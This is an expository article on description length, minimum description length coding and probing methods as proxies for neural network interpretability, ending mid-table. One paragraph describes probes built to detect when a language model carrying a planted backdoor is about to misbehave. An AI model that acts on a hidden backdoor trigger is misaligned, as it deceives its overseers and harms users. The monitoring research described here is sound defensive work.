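# Complexity and description length as measures of how interpretable a neural network's representations are

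## What complexity and description length measure

Description length is the number of bits a sender needs to transmit an object to a receiver, using a code they agreed on beforehand. In information theory and statistics, where the idea comes from, a short description is a sign that the object has some regularity. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained neural network computes its answers. Because nobody writes that procedure down, they have to recover it from the very long list of numbers that training produces. They use description length and related measures of complexity to judge whether a part of the network is simple enough for a person to understand.

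### Representations, components and features

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of learned numbers called weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and sends the result to the next layer. The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers. For each input, a hidden layer produces a vector of numbers called activations, which is the layer's representation of that input. In a language model, this vector often has thousands of entries, none of them labeled.

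According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), researchers usually study a network by dividing it into components, describing what each one does, and then testing the description. A component may be a single neuron, an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in a text), a direction in the space of possible activations, or a piece of a weight matrix. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so much recent work starts from features instead. A feature is a direction in activation space that researchers take to stand for one property of the input, such as "this text is in French", and the further the activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. The superposition hypothesis is that a layer can hold more features than it has neurons if each feature is active on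 only a few inputs.

People may be unable to understand a network's parts even when they have a list of them. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. The network used a Fourier transform, which rewrites numbers as combinations of waves, where a person would add and carry. Researchers recognised the method only in retrospect.

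The direct way to find out whether a component is understandable is to ask people. In a typical study, raters on a crowdsourcing site see the inputs that activate a neuron most, along with a proposed description, and judge how well the two match. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, object that such a study ignores the neuron's weaker responses and any inputs that fit the description but don't activate it. A proper test needs a human judgement on every input in the dataset, which they estimate would cost about $600 for one neuron and one description, with three raters. Raters also make mistakes, giving the wrong label about 13% of the time on neurons chosen for unambiguous concepts such as "lizard". By picking the most informative inputs and combining the ratings statistically, Oikarinen and colleagues cut the cost of their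 own comparison of methods from $108,000 to $720, so cost is now a weaker objection to human studies.

Developers cannot use a panel of human raters to train a network, because training adjusts the weights in many small steps and needs a score at each one. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) suggests that a model might predict how interpretable people will find a unit, and that developers could then use it to optimise networks for interpretability directly. Language models already do much of the rating. In the systems that *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reviews, a language model writes a description of a feature, and the score depends on how well the description predicts the feature's activity. The research group EleutherAI cut the cost of this process roughly 150-fold compared with OpenAI's original 2023 version, but the score still depends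 on which model is the judge. Description length can be counted in bits without a judge, though the count requires a code.

### Code length and the two-part code

Suppose a sender wants to transmit a series of symbols, each of them a, b or c, as 0s and 1s. Sender and receiver might agree on the codewords 0 for a, 10 for b and 11 for c. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can always tell where one stops. This code suits a source that produces a half the time and b and c a quarter of the time each. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the general rule: for every probability distribution P there is a code in which the outcome x has length

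$$L(x) = -\log_2 P(x)$$

bits, give or take rounding, and every code of this kind corresponds to a distribution in the same way. Probable outcomes get short codewords and improbable ones get long codewords. If the outcomes do follow P, no other code is shorter on average. That smallest average length is the entropy of P:

$$H(P) = -\sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 P(x)$$

For the three symbols above it comes to 1.5 bits per symbol, against 2 bits if all codewords had the same length.

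Because there are few short codewords, any code can shrink at most a fraction $2^{-k}$ of the strings of a given length by more than k bits. A record of fair coin tosses therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of shrinking by more than 20 bits. A string that does shrink that much belongs to a small, special set, and the code has exploited whatever makes it special. This inference holds only if the code is chosen before the data are seen. Otherwise, anyone could assign the codeword "1" to the string they have just seen and claim to have compressed it to a single bit.

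The minimum description length principle (MDL), which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 onwards, makes a method of inference out of this. The sender transmits a hypothesis H, then the data D in a code that takes advantage of H. The best hypothesis is the one that minimises the total

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H).$$

An elaborate hypothesis can fit the data closely, so the data take fewer bits to encode, but the hypothesis itself takes many bits to describe. A very simple hypothesis takes few bits to describe but leaves most of the data unexplained. The total description length is usually smallest somewhere in between.

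A string of 1,000 bits that contains 100 ones takes 1,000 bits to send plainly. It can be sent in fewer bits using the hypothesis that each bit is a one with probability 0.1. Encoding a one then takes $-\log_2 0.1 \approx 3.32$ bits and encoding a zero takes $-\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.152$ bits, so the data take 332 + 137 = 469 bits. The sender must also transmit the frequency, 0.1. A thousand observations determine a frequency only to within about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, so the sender needs to specify only one of about 32 values. This takes $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 1000 \approx 5$ bits, for a total of about 474, leaving out a small constant in Grünwald's formula. A cruder code that sends the exact count of ones, from 0 to 1,000, uses about 10 bits for the hypothesis and 479 in total.

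Suppose that the 100 ones fall at every tenth place. The two-part code still takes 474 bits, because its hypotheses describe only how often ones occur, not where. Yet a one-line computer program can print the whole string. Kolmogorov complexity allows every program as a hypothesis. It is the length of the shortest program that, on a fixed universal computer, prints the object and then halts. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at it independently in the 1960s.

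Two limits keep it from being a practical measure. It is uncomputable, since no program can take an arbitrary string and return the shortest program that prints it. And its value depends on the choice of universal computer or programming language, though only up to a constant. For any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a number c such that

$$|K_A(D) - K_B(D)| \le c$$

for every string D. One can think of c as the length of a translator between the languages. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves a similar result for two-part codes: some of them are universal, meaning that they compress any dataset at least as well as any rival, up to a constant that does not depend on the data. For very long strings the constant hardly matters, but for an object as small as one component of a network it can matter a great deal. Practical MDL gives up generality in exchange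 for something computable, by restricting the code to a limited family of hypotheses, as in the example of the 100 ones.

### Description length in neural networks

Hinton and van Camp applied these ideas to neural networks in 1993, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. They imagined a sender who knows the inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver who has only the inputs. The sender trains a network, then transmits its weights and its errors on the training cases. The receiver can use both to reconstruct every correct output. The weights correspond to H, and the errors correspond to the part of D that H does not account for.

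Sending every weight to many decimal places would waste bits, because small changes to some weights make hardly any difference to the output. Hinton and van Camp therefore gave each weight a mean and a noise level, and let training adjust both. If sender and receiver have agreed on a bell curve with mean $\mu_p$ and width $\sigma_p$ as their prior expectation, and training ends with mean $\mu_q$ and width $\sigma_q$, the weight costs

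$$\ln\frac{\sigma_p}{\sigma_q} + \frac{\sigma_q^2 - \sigma_p^2 + (\mu_p-\mu_q)^2}{2\sigma_p^2}$$

in natural units, each worth about 1.44 bits. A weight whose noise is as wide as the prior, and has the same mean, costs nothing. If the noise is ten times narrower, the weight costs about 2.6 bits.

Hinton and van Camp tested the method by predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules, using only 105 training cases for a network with 521 weights. The score was the squared error on 420 new molecules divided by the error from always guessing the average. The network scored 0.967 without a penalty on the weights' description length, hardly better than guessing the average, and 0.286 with it. Weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights, scored 0.317, so the gain over existing practice was modest. Hinton and van Camp wanted better predictions on new cases and did not ask whether a person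 could understand the resulting network.

A network can have a short description because it has learned almost nothing. They found that the solution with the shortest total description was a network in which every weight except the output bias had the same negative value, and it predicted about as well as guessing the average. They called this a "serious embarrassment" for the minimum description length principle or for their way of coding the weights, and avoided it in practice by gradually introducing the penalty on the weights' description length during training.

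### Four objects of measurement

Hinton and van Camp counted the bits needed to describe a network's weights and errors. Other researchers have since counted bits for different objects, and results about one object do not necessarily carry over to another. Each proposal discussed below measures one of four objects: the data given a representation, the activations, the weights, or the explanation.

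When researchers measure the description length of data given a representation, the receiver already has the network's activations, and the sender transmits some property of the inputs, such as whether each word is a noun. If a simple classifier can predict the property from the activations, the sender needs few additional bits. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cross-entropy loss most classifiers minimise in training is itself a code length. A short code length means that the property is easy to extract, but the rest of the representation may still be tangled.

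One can also transmit the activations themselves, for example by listing the features active on an input and their strengths. In an early step in this direction, *Minimizing Description Length in an Unsupervised Neural Network*, Hinton and Zemel (1996) derived a training objective for autoencoders from MDL. Autoencoders are networks that convert an input into a representation and then approximately reconstruct the input from it.

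The description length of a network's weights depends heavily on what the code treats as simple. Abudy and colleagues write each weight as a fraction, so 0.1 (1/10) has a short code, while the smaller number 0.02234 (1117/50,000) has a long one. They argue that penalties on the size or number of weights are not enough, because a network could in principle store an entire body of text in the digits of a single weight. Their encoding addresses this, but standard training by gradient descent cannot minimise the resulting length, so they had to use a genetic algorithm, which mutates and selects whole networks. Others measure the weights less literally. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) derives a two-part code whose length depends on how much the weights can vary without harming performance. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the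 weight matrices of a language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces, of which the model needs only a few on any one input.

An explanation is an account of what the network does, such as a program, a diagram of interacting parts or a mathematical proof. Its length is the closest of the four to what a human reader has to understand. It is also the easiest to shorten misleadingly, because leaving things out makes any account shorter. An explanation's length therefore means little without a measure of its faithfulness, or how closely it matches what the network computes.

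A network's weights could have a short description and still produce activations that look like noise to anyone who does not have that description. Similarly, a short program can print the first million digits of π, but a reader who saw only the digits would find no pattern in them. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish descriptions of activations, of parameters and of the computation itself, and they regard the description length of the parameters as only a proxy.

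### The claim that shorter means easier

Complexity and description length are measurable proxies for human understanding, which is what matters here. The claim being tested is that the shorter a component's description, the easier it is for a person to understand the component. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding practically, as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another goal, such as controlling the network more precisely.

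*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) cites Chaitin's dictum that "comprehension is compression" and defends it on the grounds that understanding a domain means having a mental model that allows prediction, and we don't need to separately store what we can predict. Philosophers have more often described understanding as a grasp of connections, or as the ability to explain and to handle novelty. Even if Chaitin's tradition is right that understanding involves compression, interpretability researchers need the reverse, and a compressed description can be impossible to understand. For example, a compressed computer file is much shorter than the text it encodes, but people can't read it.

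We could infer that a shorter description is easier to understand if code length ranked descriptions in the same order as human difficulty does. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) makes this assumption explicit and calls it a pragmatic "hope". If the assumption is false, the paper's mathematical guarantees about compression still hold, but a shorter code no longer implies an easier explanation. Many researchers have used sparsity, the requirement that few features be active at once, as a proxy for interpretability, and Sharkey and colleagues report signs that it fails in a similar way when a method optimises for it hard enough. They suggest that description length might be a better target, but allow that perhaps no proxy will be sufficient.

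## Bits needed to read a property out of a hidden layer

A researcher can test whether a layer's activations contain information about a particular property, such as each word's part of speech, even if nobody can make sense of the activations as a whole. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict the property from the activations while the network's weights stay fixed. A powerful probe may score well because it has learned the task itself, with little help from the layer. Its accuracy can therefore mislead as a measure of how well the layer represents the property, although many researchers have used it that way.

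### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018 that represents each word of a sentence as a vector. Its embedding layer, layer 0, uses only the word itself, while layers 1 and 2 also use the context. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from its vector, with 45 possible tags and about 40,000 training sentences. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

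Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On layer 1, a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe did about as well on the real task, but it could have done so largely by memorising. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised it to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

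The larger probe also often mistagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe picked up separate cues for plurals and proper nouns and combined them. If so, the distinction came partly from the probe rather than from the representation.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2 (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on layer 2 (31.4 points against 26.0). A possible explanation is that layer 1 makes it easier to identify the word, which is a strong clue to its part of speech.

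Control tasks have their own weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap, called selectivity, made it the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that a representation cannot contain the answers to a random task. Random tags depend only on the word, so a representation that identifies the word already contains most of what a probe needs to predict them.

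### Two codes for the labels

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a count of bits. As in Hinton and van Camp's setup, a sender has the labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$ and a receiver does not, but here both of them have the network's activations $x_1,\dots,x_n$. With K equally likely labels and no probe, the sender needs $n\log_2 K$ bits. If sender and receiver already shared a trained probe p, the labels would cost

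$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_i\mid x_i)$$

bits. The receiver doesn't have the probe, though, so the sender must somehow pay for it. A probe that has memorised thousands of arbitrary facts costs more than one that applies a simple rule, even if their final accuracy is the same. Voita and Titov describe two ways of paying.

The variational code pays for the probe's weights directly. Sender and receiver agree on a prior distribution $\alpha$ over the weights, and training produces a second distribution, $\beta$, that gives each weight its own mean and noise level, as in Hinton and van Camp's method. If $C(\theta)$ is what the labels cost, by the formula above, under a probe with weights $\theta$, the total is

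$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[C(\theta)\big].$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the weights, and for a single weight with Gaussian distributions it reduces to Hinton and van Camp's formula. The second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the labels when the weights are drawn from $\beta$. Training minimises the sum, so it keeps a weight only if that weight saves more bits on the labels than it takes to encode. The prior that Voita and Titov chose also pushes whole neurons towards zero, so the probe shrinks during training and the researcher can inspect the neurons that remain.

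The online code never transmits any weights. Sender and receiver agree on the probe's architecture, its random starting point and its training procedure, and they cut the labels into blocks ending at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$. The sender transmits the first block with the plain code. Both parties then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the second block. They retrain on the two blocks together, encode the third, and carry on to the end. The total is

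$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K\;-\;\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ labels. Each block is new to the probe that encodes it, so memorising earlier labels helps only if they carry over to later ones.

In a made-up example, a researcher probes two layers, A and B, using 800 yes-or-no labels split into blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400.

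| Labels in block | Probe already trained on | Bits for layer A | Bits for layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | nothing | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 labels | 50 | 90 |
| 200 | 200 labels | 50 | 120 |
| 400 | 400 labels | 40 | 40 |
| **800** | | **240** | **350** |

Without a probe, the 800 labels would take 800 bits. By the last block, the probes for layers A and B both need only 0.1 bits per label and have the same error rate, so comparing final accuracy would show no difference between the layers. The online code is still 110 bits longer for layer B (350 bits, against 240 for A) because B's probe needed more examples to reach that error rate. If the finished probe could encode all 800 labels at 0.1 bits each, they would take 80 bits, and the remaining 160 bits for A and 270 for B can be attributed to learning the probe.

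### What the codes found in ELMo

Voita and Titov reran the part-of-speech experiment with a probe of two hidden layers, using settings that had given very low selectivity. Each cell below shows the result for the real tags first and the random tags second, with code lengths in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
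| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took over 60% more bits. On layer 1, they took more than five times as many bits as the real tags. The pruned probes were also larger for the random tags. For layer 1, training cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 on the real tags, and to 272 and 260 on the random ones. A fairly small rule predicts the real tags from the activations, while the random tags need something closer to a lookup table.

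A short code does not by itself show that the labels are meaningful. On layer 0, the variational code compressed the random tags to about a nineteenth of the plain code's length. The evidence comes from comparing description lengths for real and random labels, so control tasks are still necessary.

The two approaches also seem to disagree about the layers, since the real tags have their shortest code on layer 1 but selectivity is higher on layer 2. Layer 2 still comes out ahead when selectivity is computed in bits, by subtracting the variational code length for the real tags from that for the random tags. The difference is 509,000 bits on layer 2 and 385,000 on layer 1. The disagreement therefore comes from what the two approaches measure, not from the unit. Both parts of speech and the words themselves take fewer bits to read from layer 1 than from layer 2.

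In a second set of experiments, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy in which they had replaced all the weights above layer 0 with random matrices. Across seven language tasks, the trained model nearly always gave the shorter code. For labelling phrases by type from layer 1, the variational code was 603,000 bits long with the trained model and 877,000 with the random one, and the online code was 570,000 and 1,081,000 bits long. Voita and Titov present code length as an improvement on accuracy, which had often failed to separate trained from random networks. On part-of-speech tagging, the improvement is smaller than it looks. Accuracy fell only from 97.8% with the trained model to 95.7% with the random one, but that nearly doubles the errors, whereas the variational code grew by 31% and the online code by 53%. For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code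 on layer 2 was actually longer for the trained model (56,800 bits) than for the random one (54,300), though the online code was shorter for the trained model.

The evidence that code length is stable comes from ten probe settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of the ten settings, while both the variational and online codes were shorter for the real tags in all ten. The variational code for the real tags on layer 1 was always between 82,000 and 85,000 bits long. The ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy also changed with the random seed, but their ranking by code length did not. Code length varied more for the random tags, whose online code on layer 2 ranged from 696,000 to 1,016,000 bits depending on the probe. The rankings by code length were therefore stable, but the number of bits depended on the probe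 as well as the layer, and all ten probes belonged to the same family.

### Dataset size and the choice of probe

Which layer has the shortest code can depend on the number of labeled examples. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, repeated the part-of-speech task on ELMo with datasets of different sizes. With 461 examples, layer 0 had the shortest online code, at 885, compared with 1,009 for layer 1 and 1,018 for layer 2. With 474,838 examples, layer 1 had the shortest, at 52,649, compared with 92,403 for layer 0 and 65,469 for layer 2. The best representation for handwritten digits also changed between 60 and 31,936 examples.

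They construct a case that shows why. Suppose the label is whether the number of ones in certain positions of a bit string is odd or even, and compare two representations: a noisy copy of the label and the raw string. The noisy copy is useful from the first example but never gets better. The raw string is useless at first, but with enough examples the probe can solve for the relevant positions and make no more errors. The noisy copy is therefore the better representation when the dataset is small, and the raw string is better when it is large.

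Whitney and colleagues propose fixing a target in advance. The user picks a loss $\varepsilon$ that would count as solving the task, and the surplus description length adds up only the loss above it:

$$\mathrm{SDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\big[L(i)-\varepsilon\big]_+ .$$

Here $L(i)$ is the expected loss on new data of a probe trained on i examples, and the bracket with a plus sign counts negative values as zero. In the invented example above, a target of 0.1 bits per label gives a surplus of 160 bits for layer A and 270 for layer B. Adding 8,000 more labels at 0.1 bits each increases the ordinary online codes to 1,040 and 1,150 bits, which makes the layers look more alike, but the surplus doesn't change. If no probe has reached the target, the method gives only a lower bound, as it did for every ELMo layer at 461 examples, when no layer had come near solving the task.

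The reply has limits, some of which Whitney and colleagues concede. The result still depends on the probe, its training procedure and the choice of $\varepsilon$. A ranking at 461 examples is also not wrong if no more examples will ever be available, but most interpretability researchers are asking a different question.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, removed the need to choose a target or to know the best achievable loss. They take the online code length and subtract the finished model's test loss multiplied by the number of training labels. Every term comes from an ordinary training run. They apply the measure to the fine-tuning of whole language models, to learn whether training has drawn out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. If the labels are pure noise, the result is near zero, because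 the finished model predicts new labels no better than the untrained one did. They caution that the measure describes predictive compression under a particular training algorithm and should not be taken for information about meaning or representations.

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) raise a different objection in *Pareto Probing*. They point out that anyone can "hack" the prior so that a favoured probe takes few bits to describe. For example, if the prior were centred on the weights of a finished part-of-speech tagger, that tagger could be sent in almost no bits. The online code has no explicit prior, but starting the probe from the same weights would have the same effect. Requiring the code to be chosen before the data is seen prevents the crudest cheating, but it still leaves many reasonable priors and starting points to choose from.

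Pimentel and colleagues prefer to report accuracy and complexity separately. They train many probes on each representation, plot accuracy against complexity, and keep the Pareto frontier, which is the set of probes that no other probe beats on both measures. Description length fixes the trade-off between the two, because each extra bit used to describe the probe must save at least one bit in encoding the labels. Since the frontier leaves this trade-off open, it shows whether one representation is better at every level of complexity or only for large probes.

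They argue that neither quantity is useful alone. With no limit on the probe, a layer that takes in the whole sentence holds as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, so we learn nothing about the layer from high accuracy. Whitney and colleagues make the same point with an intercepted message that contains the enemy's plan but is useless to anyone who can't decipher it. (V-information, discussed below with image classifiers, limits the reader's computing power for this reason.) Looking only for simple probes also fails, because the best representation is then a one-hot code, which gives every word its own slot and encodes nothing else about it.

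The experiments support this, but they also show the frontier's limits. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot codes and fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, beat the language model BERT on part-of-speech labelling at every level of complexity, as measured by the size of the probe's weights. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the task being too easy, since a dictionary that looks up each word's tag gets 86% of the English labels right. Changing how the bits are counted does not help much when the property is too easy to be informative. When they turned to dependency parsing, which requires working out the grammatical structure of the whole sentence, BERT pulled ahead. The area under its frontier in English was 0.57, against 0.40 for fastText, though in Marathi it was still slightly behind, at 0.25 against 0.27. They also accept that the findings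 depend on which measure of complexity the frontier uses.

### Readable and used information

A property may be easy to read out of a layer even if the network does not use it afterwards. In the control task, a linear probe read 71.2% of the random tags out of ELMo, which could not have been using them because researchers made them up after it was trained. Real properties can also go unused. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, mention information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use.

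Neither code can detect this, because both of them involve only the activations, the labels and the probe. The later layers do not enter the calculation. To find out whether the network uses a property, one has to interfere with it. Amnesic probing, which the survey credits to Elazar and colleagues (2021), deletes the property from the activations and checks whether the network's behaviour changes. If a linear probe for a yes-or-no property reads along the direction w, the edited activation vector is

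$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

Ablating the direction w removes the part of h that lies along it and leaves the rest unchanged. If the network then does worse, the deleted part was contributing something. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret because the network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same answer by another route. The deletion can also miss part of the property or damage a neighbouring one. *Refit the Probe* (2026) has a related warning in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". In another approach, activation patching, researchers take the part of the activations that the probe reads and transplant it from one input to another. If the output shifts accordingly, the network is using information in that part.

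Being able to read a property easily is enough for some purposes. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), as described by Barez and colleagues, trained linear probes to detect when a language model with a planted backdoor was about to misbehave. The probes separated triggered from normal inputs almost perfectly. A monitor like this only needs the warning sign to be present in the activations. But finding that a property is easy to read isn't enough to explain the network, because we still don't know what the network does with it.

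### Probing practice in 2025 and 2026

Barez and colleagues suggest considering description length when weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity, but they do not include it among their six standards for probing studies. Those standards are control-task baselines, the least expressive probe that will do, causal tests, trends across layers, a clear distinction between the information a network encodes and the information it uses, and stability across seeds and data splits. Many of these serve the same purpose as Voita and Titov's codes by simpler means. The finding that a flexible enough map can match any network to any algorithm supports the preference for inexpressive probes.

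Some recent studies follow Hewitt and Liang more closely than Voita and Titov. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will work when transplanted. States early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control therefore gives every position its own random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, where 0.5 is the full difference between guessing and perfect separation. *Refit the Probe* shuffles labels between whole sequences. On a parity task, its control probes stayed at chance, between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes were right at least 99.97% of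 the time, so counting bits would add little.

Researchers still use description length. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) includes a description-length probe, and *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies the online code to Chronos, a model that forecasts time series. Retraining a probe from scratch for every block takes a lot of compute, so the Chronos study updates a single probe as the data arrive and mixes in older samples to prevent forgetting. It also requires the probe to fail on a control task, where its code should be about as long as the plain code or longer, and it looks for causal evidence separately.

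## The complexity of single features in image classifiers

Probing studies start from a property that a researcher has chosen and labelled, but image classifiers also learn many features that nobody chose or labelled. Two papers score the complexity of such features by how much of a network's processing goes into computing them. *Interpreting and Disentangling Feature Components of Various Complexity from DNNs* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2020) counts how many layers another network needs to imitate part of a representation. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) measures how early in the network a linear probe can read a feature. Both scores are based on depth rather than a count of bits, and depth plays roughly the role that program length plays in Kolmogorov complexity.

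### Imitating a layer with networks of different depths

Ren and colleagues define the complexity of part of a representation as the smallest number of nonlinear steps that can compute it from the image. This number can be far lower than the network's depth. For example, a deep network trained on a linear regression problem needs little of the nonlinearity its layers provide.

Counting the necessary steps directly is impractical, so they had other networks imitate the layer. Suppose that f(x) is the activation vector the layer produces for an image x. They train a "disentangler net" $\Phi^{(l)}$, which has l nonlinear layers, to output a vector as close as possible to f(x), and then do the same with deeper nets. The shallowest net captures whatever a few layers can compute, and each deeper net adds something that the one before it missed:

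$$c^{(l)}(x)=\Phi^{(l)}(x)-\Phi^{(l-1)}(x),\qquad f(x)=c^{(1)}(x)+\dots+c^{(L)}(x)+\Delta f(x).$$

The remainder $\Delta f$ is what even the deepest net fails to reproduce. To save computation, the experiments used nets with 4, 7, 13, 25, 49 and 97 nonlinear layers, so each part covers a range of depths. The size of a part is its variance across images divided by the variance of f.

To check the method, Ren and colleagues trained networks on artificial tasks of known depth: reproducing the output of a random network with 0, 2, 8, 26 or 80 nonlinear layers. As expected, networks trained on deeper tasks had more of their variance in the complex parts. Changing the width of the disentangler nets made little difference. The split is still approximate. In principle, a disentangler net as deep as the original could reproduce everything in the layer, but in practice training does not achieve this.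 A part can therefore count as complex simply because the disentangler net was poorly trained, so Ren and colleagues offer the scores for comparing networks rather than as an exact decomposition.

Ren and colleagues also asked which parts are reliable, meaning that networks trained separately on the same task all learn them. This matters for interpretability because a description of an unreliable part may hold for only one training run. To measure reliability, they compared each network with two strong networks trained on the same task and extracted what a linear map could translate between all three. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, networks trained on more images had more reliable features, though the balance between simple and complex parts hardly changed. Reliability also rose with distillation, in which a shallower network learns to imitate a deeper one. The complex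 parts of the distilled network were more reliable than those of the original, and less fitted to the training images. They do not claim that simple parts are more reliable than complex ones in general.

Relative to their size, simple parts contributed most to reducing the training loss in networks with 8 or 14 layers, but parts of medium complexity contributed most in deeper networks. When Ren and colleagues visualised the parts, the simple ones mostly showed an object's general shape, and the complex ones showed finer detail and noise.

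Their most striking result is that the sizes of the reliable and unreliable parts at each depth predicted a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to within 2.73 percentage points on average, over a range from 28.73% to 72.83%. This is weaker evidence for the importance of complexity than it seems, because the prediction may largely reflect the size of the training set. The 25 networks differed mainly in the number of training images, from 200 to 5,000. Reliability rises with that number, and networks trained on the same number of images had accuracies within about five points of each other.

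The method has a more basic limitation for understanding a network, because each part is a whole vector containing everything computable at a certain depth, and so can mix a wheel detector with a fur detector.

### Information that a limited reader can use

Fel and colleagues score individual directions in activation space. Their score builds on V-information, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, introduced to deal with the problem of the intercepted message that nobody can decipher. Shannon's information theory allows the reader unlimited computing power, whereas Xu and colleagues restrict the reader to a family of predictors, V. The information that X provides about Y is then the number of bits by which X shortens the best description of Y that this family can achieve:

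$$I_V(X\to Y)=\inf_{g\in V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 g[\varnothing](Y)\big]-\inf_{g\in V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 g[X](Y)\big].$$

Here $g[X]$ is the probability distribution that a predictor g assigns to Y given X, and $g[\varnothing]$ is the one it assigns without X. The infimum selects the best predictor in the family V. If V contains every possible predictor, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information.

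Voita and Titov's codes, discussed above, penalize a probe for the length of its own description. V-information applies no penalty to predictors within the chosen family and excludes all others, so the choice of family serves the same purpose as the prior in a description-length probe.

Processing a signal can never increase the Shannon information it carries about something else, but it can increase the V-information. For example, decrypting a message makes it useful to a reader who couldn't have deciphered it. Similarly, every property of an image that a neural network detects was already present in the pixels, and the network's layers gradually convert it into a form that a simple reader can use.

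Fel and colleagues take V to be the linear predictors with Gaussian errors of a fixed size. V-information then reduces, up to the choice of units, to $R^2\cdot\mathrm{Var}(z)$, where z is the strength of the feature and $R^2$ is the share of its variance that a linear regression on the layer's activations can predict. They average this over the network's n layers and subtract it from 1:

$$K(z,x)=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} I_V\big(f_\ell(x)\to z\big).$$

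A score near 0 means that the feature is readable throughout the network, and a score near 1 means that it is hardly readable until the end. (One sentence in the main text of the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula and the appendix agree.)

Suppose a network has five layers and every feature has a variance of 1. The table shows how much of four invented features a linear probe can predict at each layer.

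| Feature | $R^2$ at layers 1 to 5 | Average | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| D | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

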